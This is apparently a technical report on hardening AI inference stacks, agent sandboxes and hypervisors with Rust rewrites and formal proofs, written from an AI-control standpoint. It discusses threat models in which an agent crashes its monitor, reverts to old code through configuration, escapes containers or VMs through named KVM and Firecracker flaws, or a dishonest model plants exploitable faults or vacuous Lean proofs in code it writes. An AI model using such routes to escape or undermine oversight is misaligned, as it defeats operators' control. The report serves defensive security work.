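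Parsers and media decoders are also easier to check than numerical code. For most inputs, a JSON parser has exactly one right answer, so a test can check that the old and new versions give identical results. In arithmetic on fractions, the result can depend on the order of operations. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A rewritten GPU kernel that adds numbers in a different order will differ from the old one in the last digits, so the test has to allow small differences, which can hide small errors. Speed also matters less in a parser, since parsing is a small part of the time spent on a request.

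Among the programs that handle a model's output, the C++ library XGrammar is a much better candidate for rewriting in Rust than a tool-call parser already written in Python.

Fixing the interface means deciding what goes into the component and what comes out, then keeping that unchanged during the rewrite. A decoder, for example, might take compressed bytes and return a width, a height and an array of pixels. If the new code offers the same functions as the old, other programs can switch between them without changes, and a test program can call both. Some interfaces have to change first, such as that of llama.cpp's RPC server, which uses raw memory addresses.

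Deployment is safest in stages. The new version can first run on copies of real requests while the old one still supplies the answers, and then take over a small share of the traffic. Ubuntu moved its basic commands to Rust gradually. According to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, the Rust versions became the default in Ubuntu 25.10, but 26.04 still used the C versions of the commands for copying, moving and deleting files because an audit had found flaws in the Rust ones. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that those three commands switched to Rust in 26.10.

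The last step is to delete the old code. As long as it is installed, a changed setting or an automatic fallback can cause it to run again, and an agent with access to the configuration could do that deliberately.

### The evidence from Android

The best evidence that replacing C and C++ with Rust works comes from Android. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of its vulnerabilities to 24 percent over six years, according to figures that Bradley and Sastry cite. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The 2025 figure covers changes to Android by Google and by outside projects, in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust.

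These figures show that the share is not always the often-quoted 70 percent, and sources use that number for different totals. Microsoft's figure was a share of all its vulnerabilities, Bradley and Sastry apply theirs to C and C++ code, and *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) gives "up to 70%" for high-severity vulnerabilities. Nobody has established the share for inference engines, and it probably differs a lot between llama.cpp and an engine that is mostly Python.

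Counting flaws per line of code allows a more direct comparison between languages. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. That is about 5,000 times the Rust rate, though Vander Stoep more cautiously says "more than 1000x".

The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, so from chance alone the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Undiscovered flaws are a bigger concern, because people have been searching the C and C++ code for much longer. But even if the Rust code contained another 99 such flaws, it would have 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the 1,000 for C and C++. The code in each language also does somewhat different jobs, and Vander Stoep gives no breakdown of the 1,000. The exact ratio is therefore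 uncertain, but these problems are very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep isn't sure why Google has found so few. Likely reasons are that most of Rust's checks still apply inside the blocks, that programmers wrap the blocks in small functions they can reason about separately, and that reviewers read the unsafe code more carefully.

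The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust decoder for AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on devices with Android's default memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible regions, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently overwriting other data. An inference server that decodes images in Rust could use a similar allocator as a second line of defence.

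Google achieved these results mainly by using Rust for new code. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) explains why this works by describing vulnerabilities as having a half-life. If people find and fix half of the remaining vulnerabilities in a piece of code every three years, and nobody adds more, 1,000 vulnerabilities fall to 500 after three years, 250 after six and 125 after nine. Most undiscovered vulnerabilities are therefore in recent code, so a team that writes its new code in Rust can quickly reduce its total while keeping most of its old C++.

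Much of the AI stack is only a few years old, so little of it has had time to mature. For example, the use-after-release errors in llama.cpp's web server entered the code in December 2025. The half-life of vulnerabilities also depends on who is searching for them. A capable model may find flaws that people overlooked for a decade, so age alone is a poor reason to leave a parser exposed to an agent.

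Rust also seems to have saved Android's developers time. They had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and code review took about 25 percent less time. Many of the same people write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But teams may have chosen easier projects for Rust.

### Official guidance and the C++ that remains

The US government recommends memory-safe languages but doesn't require them. In 2025, CISA announced a joint paper with the NSA, *Memory Safe Languages: Reducing Vulnerabilities in Modern Software Development*. CISA also asked software makers to publish a memory-safety roadmap by January 1, 2026. Curtail, a software-testing company, notes that this is guidance, not law, though federal purchasing rules could make it binding in practice. The date has passed, so an assessor can ask each vendor in an inventory for its roadmap.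 A useful roadmap would list components in order of priority, with dates.

Google's free fuzzing service has helped find over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects. But Google (2024) concluded that detection alone has limits, and it now concentrates on preventing new flaws.

Much C++ code will remain in use for years, and developers can make it safer without rewriting it. Google turned on bounds checks in the C++ standard library throughout its code. The performance overhead was about 0.3 percent, according to slides published by LLVM (2025). The checks uncovered over 1,000 bugs, and crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by 30 percent. Teams that build PyTorch or llama.cpp from source could try a similar option. These checks cover only accesses through the standard library's own data structures, so code that calculates addresses itself is as exposed as before.

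Bugs in which a program uses memory after releasing it are harder to fix this way. The Fil-C compiler makes existing C and C++ programs memory-safe by checking every memory access while they run. Rebert's slides cite estimates that these programs take one to four times as many processor cycles and perhaps three to six times as much memory. That might be acceptable for an image decoder in its own process, but hardly for a whole inference engine.

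### Rewriting with AI

Converting even a moderately large C program to Rust used to take several person-years, according to Bradley and Sastry. Botmonster Tech reports that in 2026 AI agents converted the 535,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and the coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode both depend on it.

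*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) explains the reasons for the change. It lists 13 fixes from one earlier release, at least seven of them for memory errors, such as using memory after it has been freed. The developers had already been running a memory-error detector on every change and fuzzing around the clock, which is more than many projects do. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, did much of the rewrite with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025.

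A smaller Google project, described in *Scaling Memory Safety*, is closer to what an inference service needs. The team used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. They then compared the two versions by differential fuzzing, giving both the same generated inputs and looking for different results. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version stayed compatible with the old one and ran as fast, but the AI's translation needed continued human oversight.

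*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a similar rewrite step by step. Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, chose the part of Linux that reads a USB camera's description of its video formats. This code had a buffer overflow in 2008 and an out-of-bounds write in 2024. Attackers used the 2024 error, CVE-2024-53104, to unlock phones. The code reads the description twice, first to count the entries and reserve memory for them, and then to write them. The 2024 error came from a mismatch between the two passes, like those Keys found in model loaders.

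The team used language models at every step. It copied the C code out of the kernel unchanged, including both passes, because a simplified copy that reserved plenty of memory could not have contained the error. It then wrote a version in safe Rust with the same interface and marked every place where the Rust departed from the C. After the team corrected one mismatch, a fuzzer ran 54,019 inputs through both versions, covering 93 percent of the branches, and found no differences.

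While investigating that mismatch, the team noticed that a value both versions agreed on was wrong. A multiplication could overflow, so the driver sometimes recorded a video frame as far smaller than it was. This made camera setup fail but did not cause a memory error. Somebody else had reported the bug ten days earlier, and Klaus later helped fix it. Comparing the versions could not have revealed the wrong value, because a faithful translation copies the original's mistakes. The team also tested both versions with the 2024 error put back in. The C version wrote out of bounds, while the Rust version stopped.

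In the last step, software translated the Rust code into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The team proved that, for every input, the code makes no invalid memory access and either returns normally, stops in a controlled way or runs forever. It also proved that the first pass never counts fewer entries than the second one writes. It has not yet finished proving that a valid description never triggers a controlled stop. The proof allows the code to run forever, which is fine for a camera driver, but a team protecting an agent's monitor would also need to prove that the code always finishes.

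Bradley and Sastry propose rewriting code on a much larger scale. A nonprofit research organisation would move 100 million lines of open-source code to Rust before 2030 for $100 million, with government and industry sharing the cost. The budget of $1 per line includes expert review and help for users who switch. They estimate savings of about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, and that 70 percent of vulnerabilities are memory errors. The 0.5 percent figure matters most, and AI-assisted attacks may already have made it out of date.

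Translation now looks like a small part of such a budget. One of two AI-made Rust versions of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reportedly cost $8,600. Stenberg (2026), who maintains the original, is not very impressed, and argues in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that writing code once was never the hard part of software. The agents had decades of work to draw on, including extensive documentation and thousands of tests. A lab's private output parser may have neither documentation nor tests, in which case the lab would have to write the tests first. Someone also has to maintain the new version.

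Rebert's slides suggest that the rest of the world's C and C++ could disappear by 2060 at the earlier pace, or by 2035 if AI makes software work 10 to 100 times faster, with a question mark after each date. An operator who needs protection now should plan for a mix of languages.

### What Rust leaves open

Safe Rust depends on unsafe Rust, much of it in the standard library that nearly every Rust program uses. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several memory errors that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found there with an AI-powered scanner. A program with no unsafe blocks of its own could trigger some of them. Bae traces the errors to three patterns of misplaced trust.

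Some unsafe code relied on other code not to panic, which is Rust's term for stopping on an error. Suppose a function moves values between two lists and runs the caller's code on each value. If that code panics at the wrong moment, one value may be in both lists, and Rust's cleanup then releases it twice. Other unsafe code assumed that code supplied by the user was correct. If a user's data type reports 8 items but delivers 9, unsafe code that reserved room for 8 writes past the end of that space. The remaining errors came from assumptions about the underlying system, such as that the operating system always returns a length within the expected range. Bae thinks automated tools can now find errors at the boundary between Rust code and that system.

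Formal verification can help check the new Rust code. *Kani* describes a tool from Amazon Web Services that checks three things the Rust compiler doesn't: whether unsafe operations are valid, whether the program gives correct results, and whether it can panic. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports on a project that has verified 989 of the library's functions against written contracts. Code that runs in several threads at once is still a major obstacle to verification.

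Outside the standard library, Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, used AI agents to look for flaws in popular Rust packages and some larger programs. The project confirmed 63 flaws by reproducing each in running software, and had sent 71 reports to maintainers by early August, with 33 fixes merged or otherwise resolved. Six of the flaws were in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and two were in Chromium's Rust code for images. The confirmed flaws include crashes, inputs that take far too long to process, ordinary logic errors, and numbers truncated before they reach unsafe code. Some were in packages two or three layers below the application, where a fix reaches users only after every package in between has released an update.

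A rewrite can handle memory safely and still have other security flaws, as the audit of Ubuntu's new commands showed. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, disclosed 44 vulnerabilities in April 2026. In the largest group, another user could redirect a file path after a program had checked it but before the program used it. Others were crashes, or changes to behavior that existing scripts relied on. The most severe, CVE-2026-35368, affected the chroot command, which restricts a program to one directory. A local user who could place files in that directory could run code with full privileges. The fix was to make chroot look up the user's account before entering the directory.

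The auditors found no memory errors, while the C versions had several over a comparable period. But corrode notes that the path errors are in some ways easier to make in Rust, because its most convenient file functions look up the path again on each call. An agent often shares directories with the operator's tools, so path errors matter at least as much for AI control as for an ordinary server.

Fuzzing rarely finds logic bugs, because they produce a wrong result without crashing the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested other ways to find them. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the test used 21 known bugs, eight of them in image-png, a Rust decoder for PNG images. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing it, eight by attempting an informal proof that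 it was correct, and none by fuzzing. When also given the rule that the code was supposed to follow, the model found all 21 with informal proofs, 20 with review and one with fuzzing. Writing down what a component must do is therefore worthwhile even for a team that never attempts a formal proof.

Fuzzing remains useful for other vulnerabilities. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared an AI system and a fuzzer that Google runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37. Their findings overlapped by only 25 percent, although separate experiments suggested a possible overlap of around 60 percent.

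### When a model writes the replacement

A Claude model helped write the new version of Bun, the runtime that Claude Code uses. Nothing suggests that the code is flawed, but people working on AI control have to consider that a model might deliberately write a replacement with a vulnerability that it or a later model could exploit. Ordinary review relies partly on the author's good faith, so the most valuable checks are those whose results don't depend on who wrote the code.

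The Rust compiler comes close to this, especially if a lab forbids unsafe blocks, but the compiler can have bugs. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, describes one, reported in October 2026, that lets code without unsafe blocks read memory after it has been freed. The Rust project considers accidental damage unlikely because exploiting the bug takes deliberately malicious code. That is reassuring for most teams, but AI control has to allow for the possibility that the code's author is malicious.

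*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports another such error, which was still open on December 3. It was one of several dozen problems with Rust's guarantees that Claude found, and the Rust project has about 178 similar issues open. A model that is good at finding these errors could probably write code that the compiler accepts but that still corrupts memory. Forbidding unsafe blocks is still worthwhile because it leaves a dishonest author far fewer ways to corrupt memory. Reviewers can also run the code under Miri, a tool that checks Rust programs for invalid memory accesses. Miri detects this error, but only in the executions they try.

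Rust code can also do harm without memory errors. It can delete files or start other programs, and a package can run a script when someone builds it. According to *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, the Rust security team found that somebody had released a new version of the popular package arrayref that depended on a malicious package, whose build script downloaded malware. Arrayref's author was probably a victim too. A lab should therefore build model-written code in a sandbox without network access, and let the model use only approved dependencies.

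Proof checkers require even less trust in the author. In Runtime Verification's project, AI systems searched for the proofs, but Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, had to accept every one. The kernel rejects an invalid proof whether its author was careless or dishonest. One of the AI systems also found a counterexample to a statement the team had thought obviously true, and the team corrected the statement before building on it.

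The checker can't verify that the statement is the right one to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 45, because 5 × 9 = 45. Researchers asked an AI system to write a faulty version of this step in Lean, with 51 as the answer. The system declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies the premise, and anything follows from a premise that can't be true, so the false step became provable. A dishonest model could use the same trick to prove a parser safe only for inputs that never occur.

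This also happens without dishonesty. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which Lean accepted 89.5 percent of an AI agent's mathematical statements, but only 60.5 percent matched the intended meaning. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. A person therefore needs to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program or the proof.

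A proof also has to be about the real program. If a model reads the code and writes its own description in Lean, it can leave something out, and the proof then applies only to the description. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written descriptions of real systems scored near 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the actual code. Automatic translation, as in the camera project, is more reliable, and any error in the translator needs fixing only once. Proving properties of the compiled code itself removes the need to trust the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude did this for security properties of 123 open-source libraries. For some old C libraries, such a proof may become an alternative to a rewrite.

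A proof of correctness covers only the code it describes. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the verified program needed to run.

Tests offer weaker protection against a dishonest author, because they reveal a fault only if one of the inputs triggers it. Suppose a model adds a fault that occurs only when a 32-bit field has one particular value. If the inputs were random, 54,019 of them would have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of including that value. Modern fuzzers do better by favouring inputs that reach new branches, and a reviewer can read the branches the fuzzer never reached, which in a small parser may be only a few dozen lines. The author of the replacement still should not choose the tests. It would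 be safer for people, or at least an unrelated model, to write the interface, the specification and the tests beforehand, and to keep some tests secret.

### Signs of a poor rewrite

The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* found that most uses of unsafe Rust are calls to existing code in other languages, such as C and C++. These calls are often reasonable, but a package that looks like Rust can still use the old C library to read data. The table lists this and other signs an assessor can look for.

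| Sign | How to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The old C library still does the parsing | List the libraries that the running process has loaded | The old memory errors are still within reach |
| Unsafe blocks increase with each release | Count them in every version, including dependencies | The compiler vouches for less of the code |
| Raw pointers appear throughout the Rust code | Search the functions that other code calls | A line-by-line translation may keep C's errors along with its design |
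| The old version is still installed | Try to switch back to it through the configuration | An agent or an automatic fallback could do the same |
| The tests changed along with the code | Run the original tests on the new version | The author may have adjusted the tests to fit a mistake |
| New dependencies or build scripts appeared | Compare the lists from before and after | They can run code that nobody reviewed |
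| Malformed input stops the whole service | Fuzz the complete service as well as the parser | An agent could use a crash to disable its monitor |
| Nobody has listed the differences from the original | Ask for the list and the reason for each difference | Other programs may rely on the old behaviour |
| Nobody is responsible for maintaining the new version | Ask who would fix a flaw, and how quickly | Published flaws would stay open |

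## Hardening sandboxes and hypervisors with Rust and with proofs

An agent's own programs can attack the sandbox more directly than any other part of the stack, and Rust adoption is further along there than in most other parts. Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose cloud runs many companies' code on shared machines, has gone beyond using Rust and proved that part of its software keeps virtual machines isolated from each other.

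### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Programs do most things through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file or send data over the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in which software handles these requests.

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the Linux kernel restricts to a limited view of the machine. A tool called runc, written mostly in Go, sets up the container. The agent's program then makes its system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the machine. That kernel is a very large C program with full privileges, so a memory error in how it handles any call the container allows could let the agent escape. Such errors still turn up. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws found by its models includes two use-after-free errors in Linux, CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074, that let a local user gain higher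 privileges.

gVisor puts a second kernel, written in Go, between the agent's program and the host. It answers most system calls itself and needs only a limited set of the host kernel's calls to do so. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly as a result. Go's exception for data races is relevant here, because an agent can make many calls at the same moment and so has some influence over the timing.

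A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the agent can control a whole operating system without controlling the host. A hypervisor divides the real processor and memory among virtual machines. In Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the kernel. A virtual machine monitor runs alongside KVM as an ordinary process and emulates devices such as disks and network cards. QEMU, a monitor written in C, emulates many devices, while Firecracker, which AWS wrote in Rust, supports only a few. Firecracker starts in about 150 milliseconds (Kani, 2023), so an operator can give every task a new virtual machine.

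| Enclosure | What the operator has to trust | Language of that part |
|---|---|---|
| Container | runc and the host's Linux kernel | Go with some C, and C |
| gVisor | gVisor, then the part of the host's kernel that it uses | Go, and C |
| Small virtual machine | Firecracker or a similar monitor, then KVM and the host's kernel | Rust, and C |
| Full virtual machine | QEMU, then KVM and the host's kernel | C |

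Every row includes C because all four options depend on the Linux kernel. The options differ in how much of the kernel the agent can reach and in what it has to get past first.

The choice is more complicated when an agent needs a graphics processor. In a container, the agent's requests go to the NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel. If the operator assigns a whole graphics processor to a virtual machine, the driver runs inside that machine, and an agent that exploits an error in the driver gains control only of that machine, which it may already control. The operator then has to trust the card's firmware and the hardware that limits which memory the card can reach.

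### Three escapes through KVM

KVM's most important job is to manage memory. Suppose the host gives a guest (a virtual machine) physical pages 40 to 47, where a page is a block of memory, usually 4,096 bytes. The guest sees them as pages 0 to 7. KVM maintains a table that translates the guest's page 5 into physical page 45, and the processor uses this table for the guest's memory accesses. If an entry pointed to physical page 48, the guest could read or change whatever was there, even if the rest of the system worked correctly.

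The tables get more complicated with nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. CVE-2026-64561, also known as Zapscape, is an error in the code that manages memory for this feature on x86 processors. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim demonstrated that an attacker could use it to run commands on the host with root privileges, which give full control of the host. The attacker needs kernel privileges inside a guest, and the host has to offer nested virtualization to that guest. The kernel developers have fixed the error by moving a validity check later, according to the title of the change in NVD's *CVE-2026-64561 Detail*.

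An agent with administrator rights in its virtual machine would usually meet the first condition, because an administrator can load code into the guest's kernel. The operator decides whether the second is met. Few agents need to run virtual machines inside their own, so switching the feature off rarely limits them, and it also protects against undiscovered errors in this code. Some operators can't switch it off, because they rent a virtual machine from a cloud provider and run Firecracker inside it. In that case, the agent would have to take over the rented machine before it could attack the provider's host.

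Two other vulnerabilities that let a guest escape KVM became public in 2026. *Januscape* (Paganini, 2026) describes CVE-2026-53359, a use-after-free error that lets code in a guest corrupt the host kernel's memory on both Intel and AMD processors. The error had been in Linux since August 2010, so the age of KVM's code is little reassurance. VPN Central's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* covers CVE-2026-46316, another use-after-free error, which affects only Arm processors. It was in the emulation of the interrupt controller, the device that signals a processor when hardware needs attention. It could also let an attacker run commands on the host with full privileges, and a demonstration is public.

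A hypervisor in Rust would still need unsafe blocks to handle page tables, and operators have no mature Rust replacement for KVM. Firecracker runs on KVM, so choosing it over QEMU improves device emulation but doesn't change KVM itself. For now, the best protection against errors in KVM is to install kernel updates quickly and turn off features that agents don't need.

### A memory error in Firecracker

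Firecracker is the best-known sandbox component written in Rust from the start. AWS uses it to run customers' code in Lambda and Fargate. It has still had a serious memory error. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in the code that connects emulated devices to the guest through PCI, a standard also used for real hardware. A user with root privileges in the guest could crash the Firecracker process and might be able to run code on the host. Running code would also require, for example, a custom guest kernel or a particular way of saving and restoring the virtual machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) gives the error a severity score of 8.7.

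The flaw affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0. AWS fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. PCI support is off by default, and the older connection method that Firecracker uses instead never had the flaw. Operators who can't update can go back to that method, though it is somewhat slower. No AWS service was affected. A reviewer should check which version of Firecracker the operator runs and whether PCI support is turned on, and look for modified copies that may have missed the fix.

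Safe Rust would have stopped an out-of-bounds write, so this one must have passed through unsafe code somewhere. A virtual machine monitor needs unsafe code because it has to read and write the guest's memory, which to the monitor is one large block of raw bytes that the guest can change at any time.

Anthropic reported the flaw to AWS. On April 7, 2026, the day AWS published its notice, Anthropic described a very similar finding in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The model had found a memory error in a production virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The error was in an unsafe operation and let a malicious guest write out of bounds in the host process's memory. An attacker could easily use it to cause a crash, but the model did not manage to turn it into a working takeover, although it did so with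 flaws in several other programs.

The post doesn't name the monitor because the flaw had no patch at the time of writing. The flaw is probably CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker, which fits the post's description of the monitor well. The type, effect and date of the finding also match, but the connection is unconfirmed. Anthropic had listed the Firecracker flaw among the findings on its dashboard by November 2026, but without linking it to the post. The post includes a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the full report, so Anthropic could show whether the two flaws are the same by publishing that report.

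Cloud Hypervisor, another Rust monitor, has had a flaw like Firecracker's. OSV's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026) describes a use-after-free, with a score of 8.9, that a guest could cause if the operator had enabled asynchronous disk access. With this option, the monitor asks the host's kernel to read or write a buffer and does other work in the meantime. The monitor could release the buffer while the kernel was still using it. Rust's compiler tracks every use of a buffer within the program, but it can't check what the kernel does with an address the program has given it. The flaw was present from version 21.0 until it was fixed in version 51.2.

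These errors are still less serious than those in KVM. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that a companion program, the jailer, surrounds each Firecracker process with ordinary Linux restrictions, as a second line of defence if someone escapes from the virtual machine. An attacker who took over Firecracker would be inside something like a container and would need another flaw to control the host, whereas one who took over KVM would already be in the host's kernel. Once an operator has moved to Firecracker, a capable attacker will therefore probably concentrate on KVM, the C code underneath it.

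### What Kani had checked

AWS had used formal verification on Firecracker for years before this flaw appeared. Its tool, Kani, is a model checker, which examines every input to a piece of code instead of a sample. The programmer writes a harness, which looks like a test but leaves the input values unspecified. Kani turns the code and the harness into a logical formula, and a solver searches for values that would break a rule. If none exist, the rule holds for every input the harness allows.

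*Kani* (2022) describes how the Kani tool checked Firecracker's emulated disk against one simple rule of virtio, the standard by which guests communicate with emulated devices. The check included malformed and malicious requests. In 2023 the work expanded to cover safety-critical properties in several core components. According to *Kani*, harnesses now run on every change to Firecracker's code.

None of this caught CVE-2026-5747. The affected PCI code first appeared in version 1.13.0, released after the 2023 work. Kani examines one harness at a time, so it can't find an error in code that no harness exercises. The flaw reached users while the checks were in use, so presumably no harness covered the faulty behaviour. The earlier results were still correct but didn't apply to the new code.

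Even where a harness exists, it may check a weaker rule than a reader would assume. The Kani paper gives an example from Firecracker's rate limiter, which caps how much disk and network traffic a guest can generate. The limiter simplifies ratios, such as 1,000 units per 600 milliseconds to 5 per 3, by dividing both numbers by their greatest common divisor, in this case 200. A loop finds the divisor by replacing the pair (1,000, 600) with (600, 400), then (400, 200), then (200, 0).

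For 64-bit numbers, this loop can run up to 93 times. The simplest method is to write out a copy of the loop for every round and check them all together, but the solver hadn't finished after an hour. Kani's developers then added an invariant, a statement that remains true in every round. Its main part was that each new pair has the same common divisors as the original pair. Kani then only had to check that the invariant holds at the start and that any single round preserves it. It completed all 202 checks in about half a second.

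But the only rule it confirmed about the function's result was that the result is greater than zero, which would also be true of a faulty function that always returned 1. A better rule would be that the result divides both numbers. This follows from the invariant, but the solver couldn't complete the last step automatically. Calling the function "verified" is accurate, but a reader would still have to look at the rule to know what that means.

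Kani's results also depend on people describing the permitted inputs correctly. As with the impossible premise in the Lean example, a harness that excludes every input proves nothing. Kani is still worth using for a team that maintains its own Rust sandbox, because a programmer who can write tests can write simple harnesses. The team should require a harness for every new function that reads data from a guest.

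### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS's most ambitious proof covers a small core, written in Rust, that it separated from the hypervisor that runs its customers' virtual machines, as Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. The core controls all access to each virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor can't reach customers' data on its own and has to make requests to the core through a small set of functions. AWS can therefore prove that virtual machines are isolated from each other without proving anything about most of the hypervisor's code.

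Hypervisors keep virtual machines apart mainly through the tables that translate a guest's pages into physical pages. In AWS's design, the Isolation Engine controls these tables. An attacker who took over the rest of the hypervisor could request changes to the tables, but the engine should reject any that would expose another customer's memory.

Full Rust has many features whose exact meaning is difficult to state mathematically. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the team therefore began the proof by defining μRust, a restricted subset large enough to write the engine in. They then described μRust's meaning in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

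The team also wrote a specification, which gives the conditions that must hold before and after each operation. For example, before an operation gives page 45 to a guest, the page must be free. Afterwards, the guest's table must contain an entry for the page, the page must no longer count as free, and every other guest's table must be unchanged. The specification is written in separation logic, a notation for stating which memory an operation may access. This makes it easy to state that nothing else changes, which is most of what isolation requires.

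To prove that the code meets its specification, the team worked backwards from the required result. If a counter must be at most 8 after the program adds 1 to it, it must be at most 7 before. Repeating this for every step gives a condition that must hold at the start of the operation, and the proof is complete if the specification guarantees that condition. The team wrote tools to help automate these steps, and AWS has published them as an open-source library called AutoCorrode.

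The proofs show that the operations they cover meet the specification, never make an invalid memory access, never stop on an error and always finish. The last guarantee goes further than Runtime Verification's proof for the Linux camera driver, which did not rule out the code running forever.

Two more proofs directly concern security, one covering confidentiality and the other integrity. Confidentiality means that if two runs of the system differ only in one virtual machine's private data, an observer outside that machine sees the same thing in both, except for information the machine is allowed to release. Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave the private data of every other one unchanged. An operator who runs an agent and its monitor in separate virtual machines on one computer wants roughly these two properties.

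Mulligan put the size of the proof at about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, while Chong, Dockins and colleagues give about 330,000 in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the proof assistant, much of this is description, including specifications of the processor, the Rust code and the security properties. People still have to check that these specifications match the real processor and the intended properties.

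The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Chong and colleagues write that the system behaves as specified "for all operations", but the coverage they list so far includes only the main functions for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility functions and part of the handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access fails. Proofs for the management of PCI devices and of the virtual interrupt controller are still to come.

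Both gaps are in areas where other hypervisor software had memory errors in 2026. Firecracker's flaw was in its PCI code, and one of the KVM flaws was in the interrupt controller for Arm, the architecture AWS's Graviton processors use. These flaws suggest that the unproved part of the Nitro engine includes some of the more difficult code. They aren't evidence of errors in the engine, which is written in Rust and also tested by AWS in conventional ways.

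The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The compiler has had bugs that break memory safety, though code in a restricted subset of Rust probably avoids many of the unusual features that trigger them. The team also proved that the locks coordinating several processors are correct, but used two other tools, Iris and Verus. An assessor would want to know how those results connect to the main proof.

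The engine runs on all of AWS's Graviton5-based machines. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, and AWS has not named any GPU machine that has the engine. An operator who rents GPUs from AWS should assume that the proof doesn't apply to them unless AWS confirms otherwise. Even if AWS extended the engine to GPU machines, the operator would need the missing part of the proof, because GPUs connect through PCI.

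The engine could still be useful to an AI lab, because most of the programs a coding agent runs don't need a GPU. A lab could run the model on GPU machines and the agent's code on Graviton5 machines. But the proof applies only to the boundary between virtual machines rented from AWS. If the lab put a hundred agents' containers into one virtual machine, only that machine's Linux kernel would separate them from each other.

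### SeKVM, an earlier proof for C code

Proving only a small core is an older idea than the Nitro engine. In 2021, Li, Li and colleagues applied it to KVM, an existing C program, in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. They didn't try to verify all of KVM because that would have taken too much work. Verifying the 9,000 lines of the seL4 operating system kernel took ten person-years. At that rate, the more than 2 million lines of Linux and KVM would take over 2,000 person-years.

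The researchers split the Arm version of KVM in two. The core, 3,400 lines of C and 400 of assembly, controls access to the virtual machines' data. Everything else, including the host's Linux kernel, runs with fewer privileges, and the proof holds even if an attacker controls all of it. The work took two person-years in Coq, another proof assistant. The resulting system, SeKVM, kept most of KVM's features and was only modestly slower.

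SeKVM shows that a proof can protect C code too, so a supplier with a small, stable C core may not need to rewrite it in Rust. Rust did make some of the proof work easier for AWS, because its ownership rules already limit which parts of a program can change which data, whereas the SeKVM project had to establish those limits itself.

The researchers also explain why it isn't enough to prove that a program produces the right result. Suppose KVM has to map a guest's page 7 to physical page 47. A faulty function first maps it to page 48, which belongs to another virtual machine, and corrects the entry a moment later. The final table is the same as with a correct function, so some earlier proof methods would have treated the two as equivalent. But on a machine with several processors, the guest can read page 48 before the correction. SeKVM's method rejects the faulty function because it accounts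 for every intermediate step. The security proofs, rather than the proofs that the code matched its specification, exposed most of the bugs the team found in its first version.

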